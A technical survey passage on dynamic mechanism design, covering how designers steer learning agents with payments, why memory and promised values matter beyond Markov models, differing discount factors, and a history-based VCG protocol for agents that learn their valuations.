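The no-regret assumption says little about how agents behave from one round to the next, so the proofs have to allow for very awkward learners. A designer that knew the learning rule could predict the effect of each payment. Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, study agents whose next joint policy depends only on their current one and the rewards they face:

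$$\pi_{t+1}\sim f(\,\cdot\mid \pi_t,\; r+u_t).$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the joint policy, $r$ the agents' own rewards, $u_t$ the designer's payments, and $f$ the learning rule. The designer faces its own MDP, with the agents' joint policy as the state and the payments as the actions. Huang and colleagues point out that people often rely too heavily on recent experience, a bias that this model can represent but the no-regret assumption may not.

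The designer doesn't know $f$, but it has a finite list of candidate rules that includes the true one. Before meeting the real agents, it uses simulations of all the candidates to find the payment strategy with the highest average score across the list. A strategy's score under one candidate rule is the expected value of

$$\beta\,\eta(\pi_{T+1})-(C_1+C_2+\dots+C_T),$$

where $\eta$ rates the agents' final policy, $C_t$ is the cost of the payments at step $t$, and $\beta$ sets how much the result matters relative to the cost. The strategy can depend on everything the agents have done so far, so it can work out which rule they follow while it steers them.

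Huang and colleagues tested this in a 500-step stag hunt. The agents' average learning rate was either 0.7 or 1.0. The table shows how often each strategy brought them within 0.01 of the target, and its average cost.

| Strategy | True rate 0.7 | True rate 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Designed for 0.7 | 99%, cost 10.6 | 100%, cost 8.2 |
| Designed for 1.0 | 13%, cost 7.6 | 100%, cost 5.6 |
| Learns the rate while steering | 87%, cost 10.5 | 99%, cost 6.1 |

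A designer that overestimates how fast the agents learn pays too little and usually misses the target, while one that underestimates it overpays.

When there are many candidate learning rules, finding the best strategy becomes too hard, so the designer spends some steps identifying the agents' rule and the rest steering them. In one test, each of ten agents had one of three types, which gave 59,049 combinations. Some types learned more slowly when payments were high, which could prolong the payments. A designer that chose its offers to tell the types apart identified them almost perfectly after 30 steps, while one that made random offers needed more than 300.

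This approach scores only the final policy, so it can target an outcome that isn't an equilibrium. For example, it could get the players in a prisoner's dilemma to cooperate at step 500, but they would have no incentive to keep cooperating once the payments stopped.

### Designs that learn the game instead

Other designs estimate the agents' rewards or preferences without modeling their learning rule. Widmer and colleagues study mean-field games, which describe a very large population by the share of agents in each state taking each action. The designer in their setting knows neither the agents' rewards nor how the environment responds to actions. The designer rewards agents for choosing each action in the target proportions, so it doesn't need to know in advance which states they will reach.

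The designer changes the target as it learns more about the environment. Widmer and colleagues assume that agents have low regret over every interval of rounds, because an agent with low regret over the whole game could still respond slowly to each change. If this regret is of order $\sqrt T$ and the reward functions are simple enough to learn, the average shortfall from the best outcome is of order $T^{-1/4}$, up to logarithmic factors.

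When agents have their own rewards, the design cancels those rewards by topping up every action to the highest possible reward. For mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, this would cost $5-3=2$ per player, which is the minimum. But in the stag hunt, the same method would pay players 1 each per round to keep catching hares, even though they would do so without payment. The proof shows that payments beyond the top-up vanish on average, and Widmer and colleagues acknowledge that cheaper methods may exist.

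*Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) makes a stronger assumption. Its agents share a state, such as the pollution level across several countries, that changes linearly with their actions, and each agent has a quadratic cost. Each season, the designer announces taxes and subsidies, and the agents immediately play the resulting Nash equilibrium. The designer estimates the agents' preferences from noisy observations of their actions. Because constant payments might not reveal enough about these preferences, the designer also varies the payments by small random amounts, which it reduces over time. Behaviour converges to the social optimum, and the average net payment tends to zero because taxes offset subsidies.

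| Design | What the agents must do | What the designer must learn |
|---|---|---|
| No-regret steering | Keep regret low over the whole game | Nothing about payoffs |
| Learn-Compute-Steer | Keep regret low within each context | The players' utilities |
| Markovian agents | Follow one of the listed learning rules | Which rule it is |
| Mean-field games | Keep regret low over every interval | The environment and the agents' rewards |
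| Linear-quadratic games | Play the equilibrium every season | The agents' preferences |

### When the agents learn in some other way

The guarantees for Markovian agents cover only the rules on the designer's list. Suppose the list contains learning rates of 0.7 and 1.0, but the true rate is 0.4. The evidence will favour 0.7 because it is closer, and the designer may become almost certain that it is correct. The designer will then pay too little and probably miss the target, much as the strategy designed for 1.0 did when the true rate was 0.7. More data won't correct the mistake, because 0.4 isn't on the list.

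A missing kind of memory is harder to fix than a missing number. The Q-learners described earlier usually choose the action with the highest estimate. Two of them can have the same policy although one rates its best action slightly above the alternative and the other rates it far above. A small payment would soon change the first one's behaviour but not the second's. No rule based only on current policies and rewards can predict both responses, so the designer would have to model the estimates too. (This problem comes from memory in the learners and can arise even if the environment has none.)

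In the linear-quadratic design, a similar error would distort the estimated preferences. A country that hasn't yet learned to reduce its emissions would look like one that finds reductions expensive, and the designer would base the country's payments on preferences it doesn't have.

No-regret steering avoids these errors because it doesn't predict behaviour, but it does require the designer to know a limit on the agents' regret. Suppose the designer expects regret of order $T^{1/2}$ and sets the bonus at $T^{-1/4}$, but the agents' regret is really of order $T^{3/4}$. Their average regret still tends to zero. However, the limit on the share of rounds they spend away from the target is now

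$$\frac{R}{\alpha T}=\frac{T^{3/4}}{T^{-1/4}\,T}=1,$$

so the proof no longer guarantees any progress. A bonus of order $T^{-1/8}$ would restore the guarantee, but both the payments and the time away from the target would then shrink only as $T^{-1/8}$.

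## What the Markov assumption and a common horizon leave out

Most of the designs described so far treat the environment as a Markov process and give every agent the same horizon or discount factor. Researchers often adopt these assumptions as a package, but the package contains four separate claims:

- The physical environment is Markov, so the next state and rewards depend only on the current state and actions.
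- The designer sees that state.
- The best mechanism can base each decision on that state alone.
- All agents look equally far ahead.

The environment can be Markov even if any of the other claims is false. For example, how a machine wears out does not affect whether the designer can inspect it or how much its users care about next year.

### A grant today or a grant tomorrow

Suppose an agent can receive a grant today, tomorrow or both. Its need today is high or low with equal probability, and only the agent knows which. The grants are the only payments.

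| Need today | Agent's value for a grant today | Agent's value for a grant tomorrow | Designer's gain from granting today |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | −1 |

The designer doesn't care what happens tomorrow. If it could see the agent's need, it would follow a memoryless policy, making a grant today only when need was high, and would earn 0.5 on average.

The designer can't see the need, so it has to ask. Suppose it uses a memoryless mechanism, whose decisions depend only on the time, the current state and the current report. All agents are in the same state tomorrow, so they all have the same chance of a grant then, whatever they reported today. (Asking again tomorrow about today's need wouldn't help, because every agent would give whichever answer brought a grant.) Today's report therefore affects only today's grant, which both types want. Both choose the report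 with the higher chance of a grant, so both have the same chance $p$, and the designer earns $0.5p-0.5p=0$.

Now suppose the designer offers a grant today or tomorrow, but not both. An agent with high need prefers today, since 3 is more than 2. An agent with low need prefers tomorrow, since 2 is more than 1. The designer earns 0.5, as much as if it could see the agent's need. But it has to remember tomorrow what the agent chose today.

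Zhang and Conitzer (2021), in *Automated Dynamic Mechanism Design*, prove that for any fraction, however small, there is an environment where the best memoryless mechanism earns at most that fraction of what the best mechanism earns. The grant example is one such environment, because the best memoryless mechanism earns nothing there.

It also fills a gap in their proof. In their printed example for patient agents, the designer wants its action to match the agent's state, but the agent gains 1 whenever it doesn't match, and the designer is supposed to make up for this later. To report honestly, an agent in state 1 would have to receive at least 1 more later for reporting state 1 than for reporting state 2, and an agent in state 2 would need the reverse. No later reward can make both report honestly. The grants work because a high-need agent loses more by waiting than a low-need one does.

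The example for myopic agents, which care only about the current period, is sound. The agent's state never changes, and nothing is at stake in the first period, so a myopic agent has no reason to lie. In the second period, the designer wants to match the agent's state and the agent doesn't want it to. A designer that remembers the first report always succeeds, while one that doesn't remember it succeeds 1% of the time if there are 100 equally likely states.

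### Adding the promise to the state

The designer in the grant example only needs to remember how much value it still owes the agent, not the whole conversation. This promised value is 0 after a grant today and 2 after a decision to wait. If the designer adds it to the state, tomorrow's decision again depends only on the current state.

Economists developed the method in the 1980s for long-term contracts. Balseiro, Gurkan and Sun (2019), in *Multiagent Mechanism Design Without Money*, apply it to a designer that repeatedly gives one item to one of several agents without charging for it, such as time on a shared computer. For a single agent, let $w$ be the promised value, $v$ the agent's value for the item today, $x(w,v)$ its chance of getting the item, and $w'(w,v)$ the promise carried forward. The designer must keep its promise on average:

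$$w=\mathbb{E}_v\big[v\,x(w,v)+\gamma\,w'(w,v)\big].$$

The agent must also have no reason to report a false value $\hat v$:

$$v\,x(w,v)+\gamma\,w'(w,v)\;\ge\;v\,x(w,\hat v)+\gamma\,w'(w,\hat v).$$

In the grant example, with $\gamma=1$, the initial promise is $0.5\times3+0.5\times2=2.5$. A high-need agent gets 3 if it is honest and 2 if it lies, and a low-need agent gets 2 if it is honest and 1 if it lies.

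Under the mechanism of Balseiro, Gurkan and Sun, an agent that reports a higher value is more likely to get the item today, but its promised value falls, which lowers its chance of getting later items. With two agents, the shortfall from the best possible average welfare shrinks in proportion to $1-\gamma$ as the agents become more patient, and no mechanism without money can shrink it faster. An older method gives each agent a budget for how often it may report each value, and under that method the shortfall shrinks no faster than $\sqrt{1-\gamma}$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and constants ignored, that is a shortfall of 0.1 instead of 0.01.

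The designer can promise only what it can deliver. If a low-need agent valued today's grant at 2.5, even a guaranteed grant tomorrow would not persuade it to wait. Earlier promises can also prevent good decisions later. Guo and Hörner's *Dynamic Mechanisms without Money* (2015) studies a single agent whose value switches between two levels, and finds that efficiency falls over time. In the long run, the agent may have used up everything the designer promised it or built up the largest possible claim, and in either case its current need no longer influences the decision.

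In the grants example, the designer can track the value of its promise with a single number because a grant tomorrow is worth 2 to everyone. If high need today made high need tomorrow more likely, the same promise would be worth more to a high-need agent than to a low-need agent pretending to have high need. The designer would then have to track the promise's value to each type.

### Memory when both sides see the state

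Promises can matter even when the agent has no private information about the state. Suppose an app shows a survey to half its users today. Filling it in takes effort that lowers a user's payoff by 0.4, and each completed survey is worth 2 to the app's owner. Tomorrow the app will advise every user whether to try a new café, except those who refused the survey, who will get no advice and stay at home. The café is good with probability 0.4, and only the owner will know whether it is. A visit is worth 1 to the user if the café is good and −1 if it is bad, and it earns the owner 1 either way.

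Honest advice is worth 0.4 to a user, just enough to pay for the survey, and earns the owner 0.4. If the owner instead recommends every good café and two-thirds of the bad ones, the owner earns 0.8. Users then only break even, but they still have no reason to ignore the advice.

The owner does best by giving honest advice to users who filled in the survey and exaggerating to the rest, which earns an average of $0.5\times(2+0.4)+0.5\times0.8=1.6$. Without memory, it has to treat everyone alike tomorrow. It then earns 1.4 by being honest. If it exaggerates, nobody fills in the survey and it earns 0.8.

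Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2023) study the general version of this problem in *Persuading Farsighted Receivers in MDPs*. The designer and the agent both see the state of an MDP, and the designer also has private information it can use to recommend actions. They show that recommendations based only on the current state and that information can be worse than recommendations that also depend on the past. However, the designer needs to remember only one promised value, which here would be 0.4 for users who filled in the survey and 0 for the others.

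Adding the promise also makes the problem easier to solve. Bernasconi and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for finding recommendations that agents can gain at most a small $\epsilon$ by disobeying. These recommendations are at least as good for the designer as the best ones that agents gain nothing by disobeying. Without memory, even getting close to the best result is NP-hard, which means that an efficient algorithm for it would also solve thousands of problems believed to have no efficient solution.

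### When the agent will not help

Promises help when the designer can give the agent something it wants. If their interests are directly opposed, the designer may not be able to learn the hidden state. Suppose a machine has one of four equally likely faults. The designer sets one switch and then another, and each fault has its own condition for being fixed.

| Fault | Settings that fix it |
|---|---|
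| 1 | First switch on, or second on |
| 2 | First switch on, or second off |
| 3 | First switch off, or second on |
| 4 | First switch off, or second off |

A designer that saw the fault could always fix it. An operator sees the fault but receives a reward of 1 whenever the machine stays broken. If the designer's settings depended on the operator's report, the operator would choose the report that left the fault in place most often. The designer therefore does best to ignore the report, and any fixed pair of settings repairs three faults out of four.

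With many switches and faults, finding the best settings is MAX-SAT, a well-known hard problem. Zhang and Conitzer use it to show that, when there are many time steps, it is NP-hard to approximate the designer's best result within any factor above 7/8. The same argument applies to memoryless mechanisms, since the best mechanism in this construction uses only the time. Giving up memory may therefore greatly worsen the designer's result without making a near-optimal mechanism easy to compute.

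The problem is easier in two cases. If the number of steps is small and fixed, a linear program finds the best mechanism efficiently, with or without payments. If the agent is myopic, the designer needs to remember only the previous state and action, and the computing time grows linearly with the number of steps. This small amount of memory makes the problem easier, as it does with the recommendations, because approximating the best memoryless mechanism is NP-hard even for a myopic agent.

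### What money can replace

If the designer can charge for grants, it no longer needs a promise about tomorrow to separate agents with high need from those with low need. At a price of 2 for a grant today, only agents with high need buy.

Dynamic VCG avoids the memory problem in the same way. Bergemann and Välimäki point out that maximising the sum of the agents' values is an ordinary dynamic programming problem, so the best plan from now on depends only on the current state. The payments also depend only on the current reports, as long as those reports are complete and all agents share a discount factor.

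A designer with some other goal can keep part of this structure. Curry, Thoma and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Design of Affine Maximizer Mechanisms in Dynamic Settings*, let the designer give each agent $i$ a weight $w_i$, and each action $a$ in state $s$ a bonus or penalty $b(s,a)$. It then runs the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\Big(\sum_i w_i r_i(s_t,a_t)+b(s_t,a_t)\Big)\Big],$$

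where $r_i$ is agent $i$'s reported reward function, and adjusts the VCG payments to match. No agent gains by misreporting, whatever the weights and bonuses. In the grant example, a weight of 1 and a penalty of 2 for granting today produce exactly the price of 2. Curry and colleagues search for weights and bonuses that serve goals such as revenue, and their mechanisms outperformed ordinary VCG in simulated auctions, scheduling and navigation tasks.

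But some revenue problems need memory even with payments. *On the Complexity of Dynamic Mechanism Design* (Papadimitriou, Pierrakos and colleagues, 2014) studies a seller who offers a buyer one item today and another later, when the buyer doesn't yet know what the later item will be worth. In the paper's example, the two values are independent. Today's is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, and so on up to $N=2^n$, and otherwise 0. At a price of $2^k$, the chance of a sale is less than $2\times2^{-k}$, so any price earns less than 2 on average. The later item's value follows the same pattern up to $2^N$, so selling the two items separately earns less than 4 on average in total.

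The seller can earn much more by linking the two sales. The buyer reports a value $v$ for today's item, pays $v$ for it, and gets the later item free with probability $v/N$. The later item is worth $N$ on average, so this chance is worth $v$. Each extra dollar the buyer reports costs a dollar today and adds a dollar of expected value later, so the buyer gains nothing by lying. The seller collects today's full value, which averages $n$. With $n=100$, the seller earns 100 on average instead of less than 4. Today's value doesn't help predict tomorrow's, but the seller still has to remember today's report.

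Papadimitriou and colleagues also show that finding the best mechanism of this kind is NP-hard if the seller cannot randomize, even with one buyer and two items. If the seller can randomize, as in the example, a linear program finds the best mechanism efficiently for any fixed number of buyers and periods.

### A record that leaves something out

A designer may mistake a summary of the state for the state itself. Suppose the designer of the two-slot machine auction records which slot it is filling but not who used the previous one. The machine itself is still Markov, because its current set-up determines what slot two is worth, but the designer's record omits that set-up.

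Suppose A had slot one in half of the trial runs. B's value for slot two was 2 in those runs and 8 in the others, so the designer estimates it at 5. The designer gives slot one to A, who values it at 9 against B's 6, and slot two to B, whose estimated value of 5 exceeds A's 4. The designer expects a total value of 14 but gets 11, because A's job in slot one reduces B's value for slot two to 2.

With more data, the designer changes its plan but still misses the best one. If it keeps running the current plan, its estimate for B falls towards 2, so it gives slot two to A as well, for a total of 13. It never discovers that giving both slots to B is worth 14, because it records the slots as unrelated and A always looks better for the first. Its prices are also wrong, because A pays no more than it did in the separate auctions.

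Recording who used slot one would fix both problems. The designer could detect the omission by checking whether earlier events help predict the next reward, as they do here. The same check would not reveal a problem in the grant example, where the current state already predicts every reward perfectly. The designer still needs memory there to keep a promise, so a model can predict perfectly and still leave out history that a good mechanism needs.

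### When agents are not equally patient

Suppose two agents share one item, which is worth 1 per period to whoever has it. The patient agent has a discount factor of 0.99 and the impatient one 0.9. The environment has only one state. If the designer assigns the item by coin flip each period, the patient agent's expected discounted total is 50 and the impatient agent's is 5.

Both agents would do better if the impatient agent had the item for the first seven periods and the patient agent had it from then on. The impatient agent would get 5.2 and the patient one 93.2. But a policy based only on the state can't follow this plan, because who gets the item depends on the date.

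Kenneth Arrow described a general version of this problem, and Milgrom (2024) completed his work in *Kenneth Arrow's Last Theorem*. Suppose that any state can follow any other and that no two agents have the same discount factor. If a policy depends only on the state and is Pareto efficient among all plans, then it is one agent's favourite. In the example, the only such policies always give the item to the same agent.

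The proof follows how the agents' relative weights change. A designer that gives both agents equal weight at the start values a reward $t$ periods later at $0.99^t$ if it goes to the patient agent and $0.9^t$ if it goes to the impatient one. After 50 periods the ratio is

$$\left(\frac{0.99}{0.9}\right)^{50}=1.1^{50}\approx117.$$

Under its plan, the designer must therefore favour the patient agent 117 times as strongly in period 50 as in period 0. A policy based only on the state uses the same weights in every period, so it can match this plan only if one agent has all the weight. The designer cannot infer the period from the state, because any state is assumed to be able to follow any other.

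(Milgrom's printed definition of efficiency compares a policy only with policies that depend on the state. By that definition the coin flip would count as efficient and contradict the theorem. The proof needs the comparison to include plans that change over time.)

The same conflict can arise within one decision-maker that pursues two goals. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of an agent that chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9.

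| Plan | Total value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 3.20 |

The agent plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. Tomorrow it faces the same choice with the same values, so it plays again and ends up with the worst plan in the table. Pitis proves that, in general, no fixed reward based only on the current state and action can combine goals with different discount factors. The proof assumes that the combined preferences must be rational, consistent over time, and indifferent between options that are equally good under every goal.

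The remedy is to add a weight for each goal to the state. After every step, the agent multiplies each weight by that goal's discount factor. After a day of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Starting work now is worth $0.9\times3=2.70$, while another day of play first is worth $0.5\times0.5+0.9\times0.9\times3=2.68$, so the agent starts work. A designer sharing the item can track weights in the same way. If the designer initially gives the impatient agent 1.8 times the patient agent's weight, the ratio falls below 1 after seven periods, and the item passes to the patient agent at the right time.

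This remedy binds everyone to the preferences they had at the start. In period 50, the impatient agent would like another seven periods with the item, but the weights now favour the patient agent by about 65 to 1. Pitis suggests a compromise in which old weights gradually fade and current preferences regain some influence.

Differences in patience still matter when the designer can use payments. Suppose a job would earn an agent 4 today but cost someone else 5 in ten periods. To a victim with a discount factor of 0.99, that loss is worth 4.52 today, so the job does more harm than good. If the designer charges the agent 5 when the harm occurs, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 values that charge at only 1.74 today and takes the job. The designer could charge 4.52 immediately, but the timing of payments also affects total welfare. If the patient agent lends the impatient one 1 today and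 gets back 1.05 next period, both gain, so payments no longer cancel out of the total as they do when everyone discounts equally.

The designer may also be more patient than the agent. Zhang and Conitzer compared patient and myopic agents in randomly generated environments without payments. Even when the agent valued every action exactly as the designer did, a mechanism that assumed the agent would be honest lost value if the agent was myopic, because the agent gave up larger later gains for immediate ones. A mechanism designed for a myopic agent recovered almost all of the loss. The designer did better with a myopic agent when their interests were strongly opposed, but with a patient one once the correlation between their interests rose above about −0.25.

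### Why designers still use Markov models

Any environment becomes Markov if the state includes everything that has happened so far, but such a state is too large to use. With two states and two actions, Zhang and Conitzer's linear program has on the order of 2 million variables for 10 steps and 2 trillion for 20. In an ordinary MDP, where the designer sees the state and doesn't depend on anyone's honesty, the best policy depends only on the time and the current state, and the computation grows linearly with the number of steps.

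Learning also becomes much harder when the environment depends on a long history. The $T^{2/3}$ guarantees for learning VCG prices depend on the designer returning to the same or similar states often enough to estimate their values. A full history never repeats within a run, so the designer would need another way to decide which past situations resemble the present one. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that AIXI, the theoretical ideal for learning in environments that depend on the whole history, is incomputable, so practical agents must approximate it.

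Even an exact reduction to a larger Markov state may not help a learner. Garrido-Merchán warns that some of these reductions require the designer to know how the environment changes and how observations arise, which is what a learner is trying to find out. Promised values have a similar weakness. To promise an agent exactly 2, the designer has to know what tomorrow's grant is worth to that agent. Offering a grant today or tomorrow requires less precise knowledge, since it works as long as tomorrow's grant is worth between 1 and 3 to both types.

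For many problems, then, it makes sense to start with a Markov model and add the few things it lacks, such as the previous user of the machine, an outstanding promise or a weight for each agent. This keeps the model's computational advantages, but the designer has to know what is missing. The formulations below differ in how much they leave out.

| Formulation | State | What the designer sees | Horizons | Who learns |
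|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic pivot mechanism (Bergemann and Välimäki) | Each agent's private state | Reports at every step | One discount factor for all | Agents may learn their own values |
| VCG in an unknown MDP (Lyu, Meng and colleagues) | State of a shared MDP | The state and reported rewards | Same number of steps for all | The designer |
| Affine maximisers (Curry and colleagues) | State of a shared MDP | The state, and reward functions reported once | Same number of steps for all | The designer, before the mechanism runs |
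| Optimal dynamic mechanisms (Zhang and Conitzer) | The agent's private state | Reports and its own past actions | Agent may be patient or myopic | Nobody; the model is known |
| Allocation without money (Balseiro and colleagues) | Promised values | Reports at every step | One discount factor for all | Nobody; the model is known |
| Recommendations with promises (Bernasconi and colleagues) | MDP state and a promised value | The state, the agent's actions and private information | Same number of steps for both | Nobody; the model is known |
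| Learned taxes (Zheng, Trott and colleagues) | A simulated economy | Incomes and trades, but not skills | Same ten tax years for all | Designer and agents |
| Contracts in an MDP (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues) | MDP state | The state and outcomes, but not actions | Long-run payoff for both sides | Designer and agent |
| Steering Markovian agents (Huang, Thoma and colleagues) | The agents' joint policy | The agents' behaviour so far | Designer plans ahead; agents adjust step by step | Designer and agents |
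| History-based environments (Ng and colleagues) | The whole history | The agents' reports | May differ between agents | The agents |

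## Mechanisms for environments that depend on the whole history

In a proposal first released in 2024 and revised in April 2025, Ng and colleagues let every decision depend on everything that has happened so far, instead of adding missing variables to a Markov model one by one. The agents may have different horizons and use different learning algorithms.

### One round of the protocol

Let $h_{t-1}$ be the record of all the agents' actions, observations and rewards before step $t$, and let $\mathbf a_t$ be their joint action at that step. A history-based environment is a rule $\phi$ that gives the probability

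$$\phi(x_t\mid h_{t-1},\mathbf a_t)$$

of each possible $x_t$, the observations and rewards that the agents receive next. The only restriction is that later actions cannot change earlier observations. A Markov environment is the special case in which a current state can replace the history.

This model comes from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for an agent that starts out knowing nothing about its environment. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward over its horizon.

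Ng and colleagues place a VCG mechanism between the agents and the environment. Each step has four parts:

1. Each agent $i$ submits a valuation $v_{t,i}$, which gives a number for every joint action.
2. The designer chooses the joint action $\mathbf a^*_t$ with the highest total.
3. The environment responds, and each agent receives its observation and reward.
4. Each agent makes a payment $p_i(\mathbf v_t)$ for the loss that its report causes the others.

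The payment follows the pivot rule, applied afresh at every step. The agents only report, and the designer acts for all of them.

### What an agent should report

A valuation has to look ahead, because an action that earns nothing today may lead to a reward later. It is less obvious whether an agent should also allow for what the other agents will do. Ng and colleagues illustrate this with two agents at the entrance to a tunnel that leads to a treasure, worth 100 to agent 1 and 90 to agent 2. Only one of them can go in. (A sleeping dragon guards the treasure, but its effect on the odds doesn't matter here.)

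| Who allows for the other | Agent 1 reports | Agent 2 reports | Who enters | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 90 | Agent 1 | 90 |
| Only agent 1 | 10 | 90 | Agent 2 | 10 |
| Both | 10 | 0 | Agent 1 | 0 |

If only agent 1 anticipates the other's bid, it expects to pay 90, so it reports $100-90=10$. Agent 2 then gets the treasure, although agent 1 values it more. If both anticipate each other, agent 1 wins again, but only because agent 2 gives up. By reporting 11, agent 2 could have bought a treasure worth 90 for 10. (The paper puts agent 1's net gain in this case at 10, but it is really 100, because agent 1 never pays the 90 it deducted.)

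The mistake is to deduct the price of the decision being made. The mechanism already charges that price, so an agent that also deducts it is underbidding. Payments at later steps are different, because today's charge doesn't include them. In the definition that Ng and colleagues settle on, an agent's valuation is its expected reward minus its expected future payments. They define the two parts separately, and together they give

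$$v_{t,i}(h_{t-1},\mathbf a)=\mathbb E\big[r_{t,i}+v_{t+1,i}(h_t,\mathbf a^*_{t+1})-p_i(\mathbf v_{t+1})\big].$$

The average is over the environment's possible responses to $\mathbf a$. The agent adds its current reward to its valuation of the designer's next choice, then subtracts the payment it will then owe. At its last step, the agent counts only the reward. In the tunnel, nobody competes with the agent that has entered, so there are no later payments and the correct reports are 100 and 90.

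### The factory

Later payments do matter in another of the paper's examples. A factory can make one unit of a product at each of two steps, and each unit spoils unless someone uses it immediately. Three agents each want one unit, which is worth 100 to agent 1, 80 to agent 2 and 60 to agent 3. Agent 3 will arrive only in time for the second unit.

We find the right reports for the first step by working backward from the second. If agent 1 has already had a unit, agent 2 wins the second one and pays 60, the value of agent 3's lost unit. If agent 2 has already had one, agent 1 wins and pays 60. If the first unit went to the absent agent 3 and spoiled, agent 1 wins and pays 80. Deducting these payments gives the valuations for the first step.

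| First unit goes to | Agent 1's valuation | Agent 2's valuation | Agent 3's valuation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 100 | 80 − 60 = 20 | 0 | 120 |
| Agent 2 | 100 − 60 = 40 | 80 | 0 | 120 |
| Agent 3 | 100 − 80 = 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The designer breaks the tie at random. If agent 1 goes first, it pays $80-20=60$, because agent 2 would have valued going first at 80 and now expects only 20. Agent 2 then gets the second unit and also pays 60. Agent 1 ends up with 40 and agent 2 with 20. They end up with the same amounts if agent 2 goes first, so neither has a reason to lie to change the order.

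Simpler valuations don't have this property. If the agents ignore one another, agent 3 reports 60 no matter who gets the first unit, since it expects to use the second. All three options then have the same total, so the first unit has a one-in-three chance of being wasted. If the agents do predict who will win but don't deduct later payments, the designer never wastes a unit. But whichever agent goes first pays nothing, while the other still pays 60. Agent 2 can make sure it goes first by reporting 81 instead of 80, without paying anything more.

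### Why honesty is an equilibrium

The proof applies the argument for a single VCG decision at every step. Suppose the other agents are honest, and agent $i$'s report leads the designer to choose $\mathbf a$. If everyone is honest from the next step onward, agent $i$ can expect $v_{t,i}(\mathbf a)-p_i$, its true valuation of that action minus its current payment. This has the same form as an agent's utility in one-shot VCG, so honesty is best at the agent's last step. It is then also best at the step before, and so on back to the start. For an infinite horizon, Ng and colleagues use a standard result that lets them check one deviation at a time.

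The proof assumes that the agent fully knows the environment. It equates the agent's valuation with what the agent will actually earn on average, so the agent must know $\phi$, including everyone else's rewards, and be able to calculate all the later reports and payments. This loses much of VCG's appeal, because a bidder in a second-price auction only has to know its own value.

The argument holds even if the other agents' current reports are false, but it requires their future reports to be honest, because false ones would change the prices that agent $i$ has deducted from its valuation. The protocol is therefore Bayes-Nash incentive compatible, but honesty is not a dominant strategy.

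The participation guarantee also requires that no valuation is ever negative. Nonnegative rewards are enough, because an honest agent then expects at least zero from every later step. But at the shared well, where one agent's overuse causes the other a loss of 5, rewards can be negative. Adding 5 to every reward would formally satisfy the requirement, but the guarantee would then ensure only that an agent ends up no worse than −5 on the original scale. This is a serious gap for a mechanism meant to control harm, since the agents it should protect are the ones with losses.

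The proof also assumes that an agent's horizon ends at a fixed step. For example, an agent whose horizon ends at step 50 counts only two more rewards when it reaches step 49. The proof doesn't cover an agent that always looks 50 steps ahead, which may want to change its plans as new rewards come within its horizon.

### Removing an agent for one step

Garrido-Merchán notes that the VCG payment has the same form as the difference reward in cooperative multi-agent learning, which credits an agent with how much its action changes the total compared with some default action. In VCG, the default is the agent's absence. The history-based protocol and dynamic VCG differ in how long they treat the agent as absent, and this difference can change the decision.

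On the two-slot machine, the honest reports for slot one are 11 for A and 10 for B, the same as the farsighted bids in separate auctions. A again gets both slots, for a total value of 13 instead of 14.

The protocol charges A 10 for slot one, which is what winning it would be worth to B if A then competes for slot two and B has to pay 4 to beat it. Dynamic VCG calculates the price with A removed from both steps. Without A, B could get 14 from the machine, but once A has used slot one, B can get only 2. The price of slot one is therefore 12. Slot one is worth only 11 to A, so A does better to leave it to B.

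The agents are honest in both mechanisms, but the protocol of Ng and colleagues maximises social welfare minus payments, whereas dynamic VCG counts payments as money that the designer receives. By the protocol's measure the two outcomes are equally good, because the agents keep a total of 1 in either case (A pays 12 of its 13, or B pays 13 of its 14). If the designer can use the money, however, the protocol's choice is worth 1 less. Ng and colleagues describe the Markov VCG mechanism that Lyu, Meng and colleagues learn as a special case of their own. But the machine is a Markov environment with equal horizons, and the two mechanisms choose different plans for it.

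If B reported its full value without deducting later payments, the designer would find the best plan. But B would pay 13 at the first step for depriving A of both slots and 4 more at the second step, again for depriving A of slot two, for a total of 17 for slots worth 14. In this example, a designer that charges for one step at a time therefore has to choose between the best plan and honest reports.

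Ng and colleagues defend the one-step payment as natural for long-lived agents that take part in some tasks and skip others. Their appendix adapts an alternative, the Guaranteed Utility Mechanism, which generalises Athey and Segal's balanced team mechanism. The agents again pay one another according to how each one's news changes what the others can expect, but an honest agent's expected total is the same whatever the others report. Since the payments always sum to zero, the agents can report their full values, and B would get both slots on the machine. However, all the agents must have the same horizon, and the designer must know or learn the environment and every agent's valuation.

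### How agents could learn their valuations

Agents that don't know $\phi$ have to estimate it. Ng and colleagues suggest a Bayesian mixture, in which an agent keeps several models $\rho$ of the environment and averages their predictions:

$$\xi(x_t\mid h_{t-1},\mathbf a_t)=\sum_\rho w_\rho\,\rho(x_t\mid h_{t-1},\mathbf a_t).$$

After every step, the agent multiplies each weight $w_\rho$ by the probability that model $\rho$ assigned to what happened, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. A second mixture can predict the payments.

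Mixtures learn quickly if one of the models is correct. If the correct model starts with weight $w$, the expected squared errors of the predictions add up to at most $\ln(1/w)$ over the agent's lifetime. For a starting weight of 1 in 1,000, this limit is about 6.9, so on average the agent misjudges the probability of some outcome by 0.1 or more on at most about 690 steps.

The agent must then turn predictions into valuations. An exact calculation would cover every possible future, so the agent uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates a sample of futures, mostly along the most promising branches. It then submits its estimates for all the joint actions, whereas normally it would just take the best action it found. Twelve agents with three actions each have 531,441 joint actions.

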